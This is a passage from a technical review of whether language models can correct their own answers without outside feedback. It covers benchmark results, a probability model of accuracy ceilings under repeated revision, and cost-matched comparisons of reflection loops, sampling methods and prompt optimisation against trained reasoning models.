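| Mistral Large | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 81.5 | 63% |
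| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 78.0 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 71.5 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 68.0 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 9.3 | 24.8 | 55.3 | 27% |

Four of the five models changed more than half of their correct answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose because they had started with few correct answers, as GPT-4.1 had in the CLIO test.

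Random switching could explain much of that rise. Each question had at least five options, so guessing would score at most 20%. The first four models started below that, between 9.5% and 16.5%, probably because of how the organisers had selected the questions, so a model that dropped its first choice and guessed would often improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro started well above chance, and its percentages correspond to 17 wrong answers corrected and 15 right answers changed to wrong ones. Random switching doesn't explain CLIO's result, because most HLE questions need an exact answer, which is hard to guess.

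Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each BBEH task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Average gains from revision rose with both ease of verification (correlation 0.65) and reasoning (0.54). Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, and by 12.7 on time arithmetic. It lowered scores by 4.3 points on movie recommendations and by 3.4 on a task about sarcasm.

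But the ratings are rough. The judges gave zebra puzzles only 36 out of 100 for ease of verification, even though a finished solution can be checked against each clue. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with ease of verification was just 0.13.

Stav and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, the model changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

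### How much depends on the first answer

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested many more models, 29 in total, with a single round of revision. The tests were GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The results were worst on BoolQ, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models.

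A model can be good at correcting its errors and still become less accurate when it revises its answers. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But it had started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it lost 159 right answers and gained 122. A formula that predicts accuracy over repeated rounds of revision starts from these two rates.

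In a separate comparison of five revision prompts on BoolQ, average accuracy across 11 models fell with every prompt. It fell least with a neutral prompt and more with prompts that pushed the model to switch answers. Zhang also trained a small program to decide from the first answer whether revision was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the program choosing. For another model on Corr2Cause, accuracy was 56.1% with the program choosing, compared with 83.7% with revision every time. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the available records don't establish that every program was tested on new questions.

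One of Zhang's largest gains was on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. But Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured 81.6% for the same model on a sample from GSM8K, without any correction. Zhang's first prompt may have left little room for working through the problem, in which case the second call let the model do some of the reasoning it should have done at the start.

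Tie and colleagues built the CorrectBench benchmark to compare intrinsic self-correction with methods that use external feedback. They used about 100 questions from each test and averaged the results over several models. The table shows the change in percentage points from a plain prompt. The RARR method searches the web for evidence about a draft.

| Method | Outside information | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
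|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | No | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 |
| CoVe | No | −1.4 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.9 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +2.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 | +8.3 |
| RARR | Yes | +0.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 | +18.3 |

Reflexion gives the clearest contrast, because removing its tools turned gains into large losses on three of these four tests. But it was designed to use tools, so the version without them isn't a good example of intrinsic self-correction. Self-Refine used no outside information and matched or beat RARR on most of the tests.

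The large gains on GPQA are hard to trust. The plain prompt averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 22.5%, less than half of what OpenAI reports for it on GPQA Diamond, though the two sets of questions aren't identical. A score below chance suggests a fault in the plain prompt or in how its answers were read. If so, a second call could raise the score without correcting any scientific errors.

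CorrectBench may also have repeated the problem that Huang and colleagues identified. A sample record for Reflexion includes the message "Answer is CORRECT" after the model submits its answer. If the program also gave this feedback in the scored runs, it was using the answer key.

Tie and colleagues also counted corrections and new errors separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder tests. CoVe corrected 41% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong, while the figures for RARR were 47% and 4.5%. RARR's use of web evidence therefore helped modestly with both. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had partly trained on R1's reasoning, gained little from any of the methods.

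### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

When a model misses one of its own mistakes, it may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. In the simplest case the error was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Other test sets used faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Tsui defines the blind spot as

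$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well in both places, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own text. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. These models were often capable of correcting the error but continued without doing so when it was in their own text.

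Tsui attributes this to post-training data, which contains mostly polished answers and few corrections. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, many of which included corrections, cut its blind spot on altered GSM8K solutions from 0.97 to 0.35. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these tests from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to R1's 90.8%. However, every item in these tests contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

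A reflection loop avoids part of the blind spot because it sends the draft back as text in a new prompt. But it has to find mistakes the model made itself, which are harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui put such mistakes in the user's message, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The example prompt doesn't include an instruction to look for mistakes, so a loop that includes one might catch more. Still, a model may fail to recognise most of its own mistakes when it rereads them.

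Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in solutions while models were still writing them. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model altered this text, and the first model continued without being told about the change. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself.

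On GSM8K, R1 solved 89.3% of the problems after an error in its own reasoning, compared with 96.4% normally. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%. QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, solved 66.4% when the altered text was its own but only 24.0% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's checking depends on a familiar writing style.

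R1's result shows that a trained model can make real corrections, even though most of its reflections in ordinary use confirm its first answer. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the test was relatively easy. Many of the planted errors contradicted a number or phrase in the question, so the model could find them by rereading it. Rereading the question wouldn't reveal a mistaken belief about biology if nothing in it contradicted that belief.

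### Repair with the correct answer in view

In the remaining experiment, the models didn't have to detect their mistakes. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight small models (1.5 to 8 billion weights) on arithmetic and logical reasoning. When a model answered wrongly, the program showed it the correct answer next to its own reasoning. The model then wrote itself a hint, meant to help without giving the answer away, and tried the question again with only that hint.

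Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The hints probably contributed less than that, because the program retried only wrong answers, and some retries would have succeeded without a hint. The models with reasoning training gained no more than the others. Gains were smaller when hints were longer, and many of the long hints contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

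Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't repair its reasoning even when given the answer is unlikely to do so without it. That is reasonable for these small models, but a model might identify its mistake and still write a poor hint. Larger models might be better at both identifying mistakes and writing hints.

### Which science questions are easier to check than to answer

Together, the experiments suggest that intrinsic self-correction works when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can compare a SAT solution with the clauses, or an overtime rate with the question, even if its first answer was wrong. If checking requires the same knowledge as answering, the model is likely to repeat its original mistake or replace a right answer with a plausible wrong one.

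Some science questions meet this condition. Working out how a disease passes through a family can be difficult, but a model can check a proposed pattern of inheritance against each relative in turn. It can also count the atoms on both sides of a chemical equation, substitute a proposed solution back into a differential equation, or confirm that a formula gives the right units. These checks can expose an error without requiring the insight needed to find the answer. They may not prove the whole answer, since an equation can balance and still describe a reaction that doesn't happen.

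Many other questions don't contain the information needed to check an answer. If a model misremembers which receptor a drug blocks, nothing in the question will reveal the mistake. The earlier question about oxygen consumption is similar. A model that remembers the proton gradient will probably answer correctly at once, and one that doesn't will have no good reason to reject its draft. A loop needs external feedback to correct mistakes on such questions.

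Some of HLE's biology questions have answers that can be checked from the information given, such as a pedigree, while others depend on remembered facts. If self-criticism produced CLIO's gain, the gain should be largest on the first kind. Cheng and colleagues report scores only by subject, and a subject such as genetics includes both kinds, so their scores can't test this.

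## A probability model of repeated self-correction

A round of self-correction can fix wrong answers and make right ones wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures these effects with two probabilities. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a right answer stays right after a round, and the critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used CL and CS, measured over a single round, to predict a model's accuracy after many rounds.

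### From two rates to a ceiling

Suppose a model has answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, with a CL of 0.9 and a CS of 0.3. In the next round it keeps 54 of its 60 right answers and fixes 12 of its 40 wrong ones, which makes 66. In general, if $Acc_t$ is the accuracy after round $t$,

$$Acc_t = Acc_{t-1}\cdot CL + (1 - Acc_{t-1})\cdot CS$$

Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it fixes. If $U$ is the accuracy at that point, then $U(1-CL) = (1-U)\,CS$, and so

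$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

In the example, $U$ is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Since $U$ satisfies the first equation too, subtracting one version from the other gives the speed of approach:

$$U - Acc_t = (CL - CS)(U - Acc_{t-1}), \quad\text{so}\quad Acc_t = U - (CL-CS)^t\,(U - Acc_0)$$

In this example, each round multiplies the gap by 0.6, so it shrinks from 15 points to 9 and then to 5.4, while accuracy rises from 60% to 66% and then to 69.6%.

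Yang and colleagues' upper bound, $U$, holds only for a loop that starts below it. A loop that starts above it loses accuracy. For example, the rates Zhang measured for Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ put $U$ at 86.5%, but the model started at 89.3%, so revision could only lower its accuracy.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the same condition as a break-even rule. Revision helps only if

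$$\frac{CS}{1-CL} > \frac{Acc_0}{1-Acc_0}$$

To improve accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones: more than 3 times higher if its starting accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times if it is 95%. Reitich notes that Aofan Liu and Jingxiang Meng independently reached the same equation and rule in 2026.

### Three corollaries and their tests

Yang and colleagues draw three consequences from the formula:

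- The final accuracy depends only on CL and CS, and not on where the model started.
- Accuracy settles faster when CL − CS is smaller. After ten rounds, 35% of the original gap remains if the difference is 0.9, but only about a ten-millionth if it is 0.2.
- If the model never spoils a right answer (CL = 1), accuracy climbs to 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with eight models and eight datasets, over five rounds in which the program asked the question again and passed on only the latest answer. They estimated the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round and plotted the predicted curve beside the measured one. The curves lie close together, but Yang and colleagues judged the fit by eye and gave no error figure. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset because of the cost.

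To test the first corollary, they gave Llama 3 8B starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Accuracy ended up at the same value each time, so even the answers that started 100% correct became less accurate. For the second, they compared Llama 3 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, which had a larger CL − CS and settled more slowly, as predicted. The test of the third is weaker because the program stopped revising once an answer was right and counted all later answers as right, which makes CL equal to 1 by construction.

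*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same probability model to reasoning models. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted and actual final accuracies differed by an average of 2.88 percentage points over five mathematics tests. This is encouraging, but how strongly it supports the probability model depends on where the rates came from. Once a run has settled, gains and losses balance, so rates counted during that run will reproduce its accuracy almost automatically. Predicting final accuracy from the first round alone, as Yang and colleagues did, is a harder test.

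### Two worked examples

Stav and colleagues published enough outcome counts for DeepSeek V3.1 to calculate a ceiling on two very different tasks. Their experiment had only one round of revision, so all values in this table after that round are calculated from the formula rather than measured.

| | HLE, multiple-choice | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 13.5% | 78.6% |
| CL | 5.0/13.5 = 0.37 | 78.2/78.6 = 0.995 |
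| CS | 15.0/86.5 = 0.17 | 14.5/21.3 = 0.68 |
| After one round (measured) | 20.0% | 92.7% |
| After two rounds (calculated) | 21.3% | 97.2% |
| Ceiling | 21.6% | about 99% |

On HLE, the first round achieves four-fifths of the possible improvement, and unlimited further rounds would add less than two points. On SAT, revision could in principle solve nearly every puzzle. The two differ mainly because of CL. At the ceiling, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is CS/(1 − CL), which is well over 100 to 1 for SAT and about 1 to 3.6 for HLE. The model keeps nearly every right SAT answer because it can check each one against the clauses, but it has no such check for most HLE questions.

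The formula implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on the task and the model. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because the ceilings they measured were not very high. The SAT result shows that this claim is too strong.

The HLE figures come from only 200 questions, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 15% to 30% after allowing for sampling error in both rates. Even the measured improvement, with 30 wrong answers corrected and 17 correct answers made wrong, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.08.

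### How much of the HLE gain could be guessing?

The same values of CL and CS can result from real correction or from guessing again. Whenever CL is larger than CS, they equal the rates that would result if the model kept its answer with probability CL − CS and otherwise drew a new one that was right with probability $U$. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 behaves as if it keeps its answer 20% of the time and otherwise draws a new one that is right 21.6% of the time, close to the 20% expected from a random choice among five options.

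Suppose the new answer really is a random choice among $k$ options. The expected gain from one round is then

$$\big(1-(CL-CS)\big)\left(\frac{1}{k} - Acc_0\right) = 0.80\left(\frac{1}{k} - 0.135\right)$$

With five options, the minimum on HLE, guessing would add 5.2 points, most of the 6.5 that Stav and colleagues measured. It would add 2.5 points with six options and 0.6 with seven, and would slightly lower the score with eight. The paper doesn't report how many options its 200 questions have, so guessing could explain most of the gain or almost none of it. Comparing revision with random changes to the same share of answers would help show how much it explains.

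DeepSeek V3.1 fixed 34 of its 50 wrong SAT answers. Guessing can't explain this, because a random assignment would very rarely satisfy every clause.

### What a perfect judge does to the curve

When a program stops revising as soon as an answer matches the answer key, the model can't spoil a right answer. CL is then 1, and the formula becomes

$$Acc_t = 1 - (1-CS)^t\,(1-Acc_0)$$

This has the same form as the formula for pass@k. Any CS above zero drives accuracy towards 100% over repeated rounds, even if every fix is a lucky guess. With DeepSeek V3.1's CS of 0.17 on HLE, accuracy would be 28.5% after one round, 67% after five and 87% after ten. Without the answer key, the same model with the same CS would never exceed 21.6%.

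This accounts for much of the gap that Huang and colleagues found between loops with and without correct labels. Reitich calculates from their totals for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems that, with the labels, the model fixed exactly four wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones. Without the labels, it changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones in the first round.

An imperfect outside check can still be valuable. If a check preserved 95% of DeepSeek V3.1's right answers on HLE and left CS unchanged, the ceiling would rise from 21.6% to 78%. A laboratory measurement or a reliable test of a program could serve as the check, provided it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

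### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all questions alike, but some are much easier to correct than others. Suppose half the questions are easy to correct (CL 0.95, CS 0.6) and half are hard (CL 0.4, CS 0.05), and the model initially answers 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. CL and CS measured over the whole set in the first round predict an accuracy ceiling of 63%. The true ceiling is 50%, the average of 92% for the easy half and 8% for the hard half. The prediction is too high because the model soon fixes most of its mistakes on easy questions, leaving mostly mistakes on hard ones.

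Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, show how large such differences can be. They took nine AIME problems that an 8B reasoning model couldn't solve by majority voting, and had it check and revise its answers for 80 rounds in each of 64 runs. Average accuracy rose from 18% to 80% on one problem and reached 25% on another that the model had failed in all 128 ordinary attempts. On three others, accuracy stayed at or near zero. Wang and colleagues tried to predict CL and CS for individual questions, but the estimates were so unstable that they went back to averages for each dataset.

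A change in the mix of questions causes similar errors. Reitich measured the two rates on generated arithmetic problems, where one model solved each problem again after seeing another model's solution. When new problems had the same mix of difficulty, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When the new problems all came from one level of difficulty, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. CL and CS values measured on school arithmetic are therefore a poor guide to a loop's performance in biology.

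The rates may also change from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant over several rounds, but only showed this for Llama 3 8B. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and almost none after that. If CS had stayed constant and there had been no losses, it would have corrected 49% by the third round. GPT-3.5 kept improving and reached 68%. The paper attributes the difference to the larger share of calculation slips among GPT-3.5's errors (62%, compared with 22% for DeepSeek), because errors in setting up a problem are harder to fix by looking again.

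The formula also assumes that the next answer depends only on whether the latest one is right. Self-Refine violates this assumption by putting every earlier draft and comment in the prompt. Even when the program passes on only the latest answer, the chance of correction can depend on which wrong answer it is. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. Its draft gave about 74.37. The check rejected this after miscalculating the sum at another point as 70.07, which is below the true minimum of about 70.91. The revision then reached the correct answer. The formula counts this as a wrong answer becoming right, but a bad calculation triggered the correction, and the check might have accepted a different wrong draft.

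Loops with several branches don't fit the model either, because they can combine answers. Liu and colleagues took the most common answer across their 64 runs and solved five of the nine problems. On two of the five, only 20% to 25% of the individual answers were right, but the wrong answers varied so much that the right one was still the most common. Outside evidence also breaks the model. A search result or a measurement can change both rates in the round when it arrives, so the rates from earlier rounds no longer predict what follows.

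CLIO branches and merges its results, so the recurrence doesn't describe its internal steps. One could still treat a complete CLIO run as a single round with its own CL and CS, but the published totals don't determine either value. Right answers rose from 13 to 34, so CLIO fixed between 21 and 34 of GPT-4.1's 139 wrong ones, a CS of 0.15 to 0.24. It may have kept any number of the 13 right answers, so its CL could be anything from 0 to 1.

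## Loops and trained reasoning models compared at equal cost

A program that answers a question 20 times will usually beat one that answers it once, even if it never criticises its answers. A fair comparison between a reflection loop and a trained reasoning model therefore has to give both the same resources. The comparison in which CLIO beat o3 didn't do this, because Cheng and colleagues merged several runs of CLIO but used a single run of o3.

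### What has to be equal

Researchers usually compare methods at equal token counts, because the number of calls is a poor measure of cost. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other on the 2025 AIME, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Input tokens also count, because a loop resends the question, draft and critique in every round. Waiting time can differ even when token counts match, because a program can collect votes in parallel but can't start a critique until the draft is finished.

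Training adds a one-off cost. If training costs $F$, and the trained model then answers each question for $c_{\text{trained}}$ while a loop needs $c_{\text{loop}}$, training becomes the cheaper option after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{loop}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

questions. DeepSeek spent about $202,000 on training R1-Zero. Against a loop that costs five cents more per question, that sum pays for itself after about 4 million questions. A laboratory with a thousand questions would never recover it, but a laboratory rarely has to pay it, because the developer spreads the cost over all its users.

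A reflection loop needs to beat two baselines, majority voting and a longer first attempt. If the loop does no better than a vote that uses the same number of tokens, its critiques did not justify the tokens they used. The longer first attempt is needed because models often reach their token limit before they finish, so a second call may help only by giving the model room to complete its answer.

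### Ordinary models with up to 256 samples

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models over a wide range of budgets. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from five ordinary models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and up to 100 from reasoning models. The tests included GPQA Diamond, the 2024 AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The methods included majority voting; best-of-N, in which the model scores its own answers and the program returns the highest-scoring one; and sequential revision, in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer. No method used a trained scorer.

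The ordinary models levelled off below the reasoning models however many samples they had. Wang and colleagues call this plateau the "reasoning floor". In the most direct comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, even with 256 samples, didn't match a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. Ordinary models were efficient only at very small budgets.

For reasoning models, majority voting beat almost every other method, including sequential revision. For ordinary models, the more elaborate methods occasionally beat voting. The case against revision is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran each revision method only once to save money. Their feedback prompt also began "Since we have a weak Answer", which encourages the model to change correct answers.

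Wang and colleagues also cut reasoning models off partway through their traces and made them answer immediately. As the cuts got more severe, accuracy fell to about the level of the ordinary models, so the reasoning models' advantage depended on the text they wrote while answering. Kang and colleagues saw a much smaller loss when they cut traces short, which fits this result because their system waited until the model had stated a possible answer.

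Most of the reasoning models in this study were distilled from R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Some of the gap may therefore come from what they learned from R1, a far larger model. Nearly all the models date from 2024 or January 2025, so they are also old by now.

A newer experiment avoids both problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base, trained a copy of it with GRPO, and tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their published scores allow a comparison of cost:

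| | Problems solved, of 120 | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, one answer | 12 | 3,248 |
| Pretrained model, majority of 16 | 20 | about 52,000 |
| Trained model, one answer | 23 | 6,504 |
| Trained model, majority of 16 | 31 | about 104,000 |

The difference between 20 and 23 problems could be due to chance, but the pretrained model needed eight times as many tokens to get that close. Voting also raised the trained model's score by the same amount as the pretrained model's.

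The pretrained model produced at least one right answer to 36 of the problems, but voting selected a right answer for only 20. To close the gap, a loop around an ordinary model would need a much better way to select answers than voting.

Balachandran and colleagues estimated the benefit of perfect selection by counting a question as solved if any of five answers was right. On GPQA Diamond, this brought GPT-4o within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score. That result overstates GPT-4o's ability, because five random guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time. Lucky guesses are rare on AIME and a type of satisfiability puzzle, which require open answers. On those tasks, even perfect selection left a large gap between GPT-4o and the models trained to reason.

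### A different way of sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, came closer to matching a trained model without changing any weights. Their method, power sampling, is designed to choose each complete answer $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the model's probability of writing $x$ and $\alpha = 4$. This strongly favours answers that the model was already likely to write.

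Low-temperature sampling serves a similar purpose, but it adjusts probabilities one token at a time without accounting for what comes next. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 begins with B 84% of the time, because B's total probability is higher. Power sampling begins with A 61% of the time, because $0.4^4$ is larger than $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$. Power sampling is therefore less likely to choose an opening that has a high total probability but leads only to improbable answers.

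No program can calculate $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts the new text $x'$ in place of the old text $x$ with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$
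where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of producing $x'$ by rewriting $x$.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

Like a reflection loop, this method drafts and revises, but without written criticism. The model's own token probabilities determine which draft is kept. Karan and Du compared it with models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives their results on GPQA Diamond.

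| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling answered two fewer questions correctly than GRPO with the first model, seven fewer with the second and one more with the third. On a 198-question test, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. All the scores are within 15 percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing, and the GRPO models had trained on mathematics rather than science. Power sampling therefore nearly matched a modest amount of training in another subject, which is far short of matching a model such as o3.

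With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature alone supplied 7.5 of the 11.1 points gained on GPQA and 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500, without extra computation. Power sampling supplied the rest, but it generated 8.84 times the usual number of tokens for answers averaging 679 tokens. With the same settings, this multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so an answer ten times as long would need about 88 times the usual tokens. Karan and Du note that running their sampler on a set of questions generates about as much text as one pass of GRPO training with eight attempts per question on a set of the same size. The sampler must generate that much text again for every new set of questions.

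Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power sampling works as a search for probable text, which is a simpler explanation than its theory suggests. With $\alpha$ at 4, the sampler accepts a rewrite almost only when the new text is more probable. They also tested a simple method, which draws 16 low-temperature answers and keeps the one with the highest average token probability, against a faster sampler with the same target from *Power-SMC* (2026). On GPQA, the simple method scored slightly higher with all three models, for example 32.2% against 31.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports the opposite order for what appears to be the same model, with 28.2% for the most probable of 32 answers, 31.8% for the original sampler and 34.9% for a new version. These differences amount to between one and 13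 questions, so it isn't settled which method is better.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely than any sampler does. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave very short answers, because shorter texts tend to have a higher total probability. The samplers avoid this failure only because they never fully match that distribution.

The method did worse on harder mathematics. Zhang and colleagues ran the original sampler on three pretrained models and found that it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO on MATH-500. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token, which requires no extra computation. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

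They then looked for what the sampler was missing. In one experiment the pretrained model wrote the answer, but the program substituted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed. This happened at 4% of positions and recovered about 90% of the gain on AIME. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model writes "Wait" often, and its advantage seems to depend on where it does so. A loop that prompts for criticism after every draft, whatever the draft contains, is more like this rule than like the trained model.

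### Reflection that rewrites the instructions

Written reflection can also be used to improve a system's prompts before any user asks a question. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *GEPA* and compared the result with GRPO. GEPA runs the system on a few training examples and collects its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model then identifies what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new prompt scores better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and keeps it as a candidate.

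When choosing which prompt to build on, GEPA favours those that achieve the top score on at least one example, even if their average isn't the best. This lets it carry what works on an unusual case into later prompts. With Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always chose the candidate with the best average.

The table shows results with Qwen3 8B. A rollout is one attempt at a task, including its scoring.

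| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private information (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
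| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did best on tasks where a good instruction can supply what the system lacks. On HotpotQA, for example, it produced a prompt instructing the model to search for related topics missing from the first document instead of rephrasing the question. It lost by only about two problems out of 30 on AIME, the task closest to those used in reasoning training.

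The GRPO runs in this comparison were also small. Training R1-Zero took about 5.3 million attempts, over 200 times as many as GRPO had here. Agrawal and colleagues therefore show that reflection makes better use than GRPO of a few thousand attempts, which is all most users have. They don't show that reflection can replace the training that produces a reasoning model.

GEPA leaves the weights unchanged, but like GRPO it needs a set of training examples and a way to score the answers. As with training, most of the computation happens before the first real question, and each answer afterwards needs only a normal run with a longer prompt. One clear advantage is that it works on models whose weights are private. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, and prompts developed with Qwen3 8B raised the same average to 62.0 without further optimization.

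### Checking a reasoning model's answers

Most current loops contain a reasoning model, so extra tokens can go either to checking its answer or to a longer first attempt. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared these options in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, using Qwen3-4B as a frozen reasoning model. After a first attempt of up to 4,096 tokens, the model could verify its answer with at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and was told to change the answer only if a check failed. A small classifier, trained on 2,000 problems with known answers, predicted when verification was likely to fix a mistake.

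| Policy | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Verify every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Verify selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| First attempt, limit 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

On MATH-500, verification raised accuracy by about 17 points over the short first attempt alone. But doubling the first attempt's token limit gave nearly the same accuracy as selective verification and used 28% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the higher limit used slightly fewer tokens than the lower one, because fewer attempts hit the limit and needed an extra call to extract an answer.

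On GSM8K, most of the apparent correction came from completing unfinished attempts. Only 38 of the 1,319 first attempts reached the token limit, and verification raised accuracy on these from 15.8% to 52.6%. On the attempts that had finished normally, verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

The checks themselves helped somewhat on MATH-500, where selective verification scored 2.7 points higher than simply asking the model to continue and revise, with almost the same number of tokens. Choosing which answers to verify also cut the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong, from 2.2% to 1.0%. On CommonsenseQA, verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, while voting over five answers raised it to 78.4% using five times the tokens. Dip and colleagues advise setting the length of the first attempt before adding any verification.

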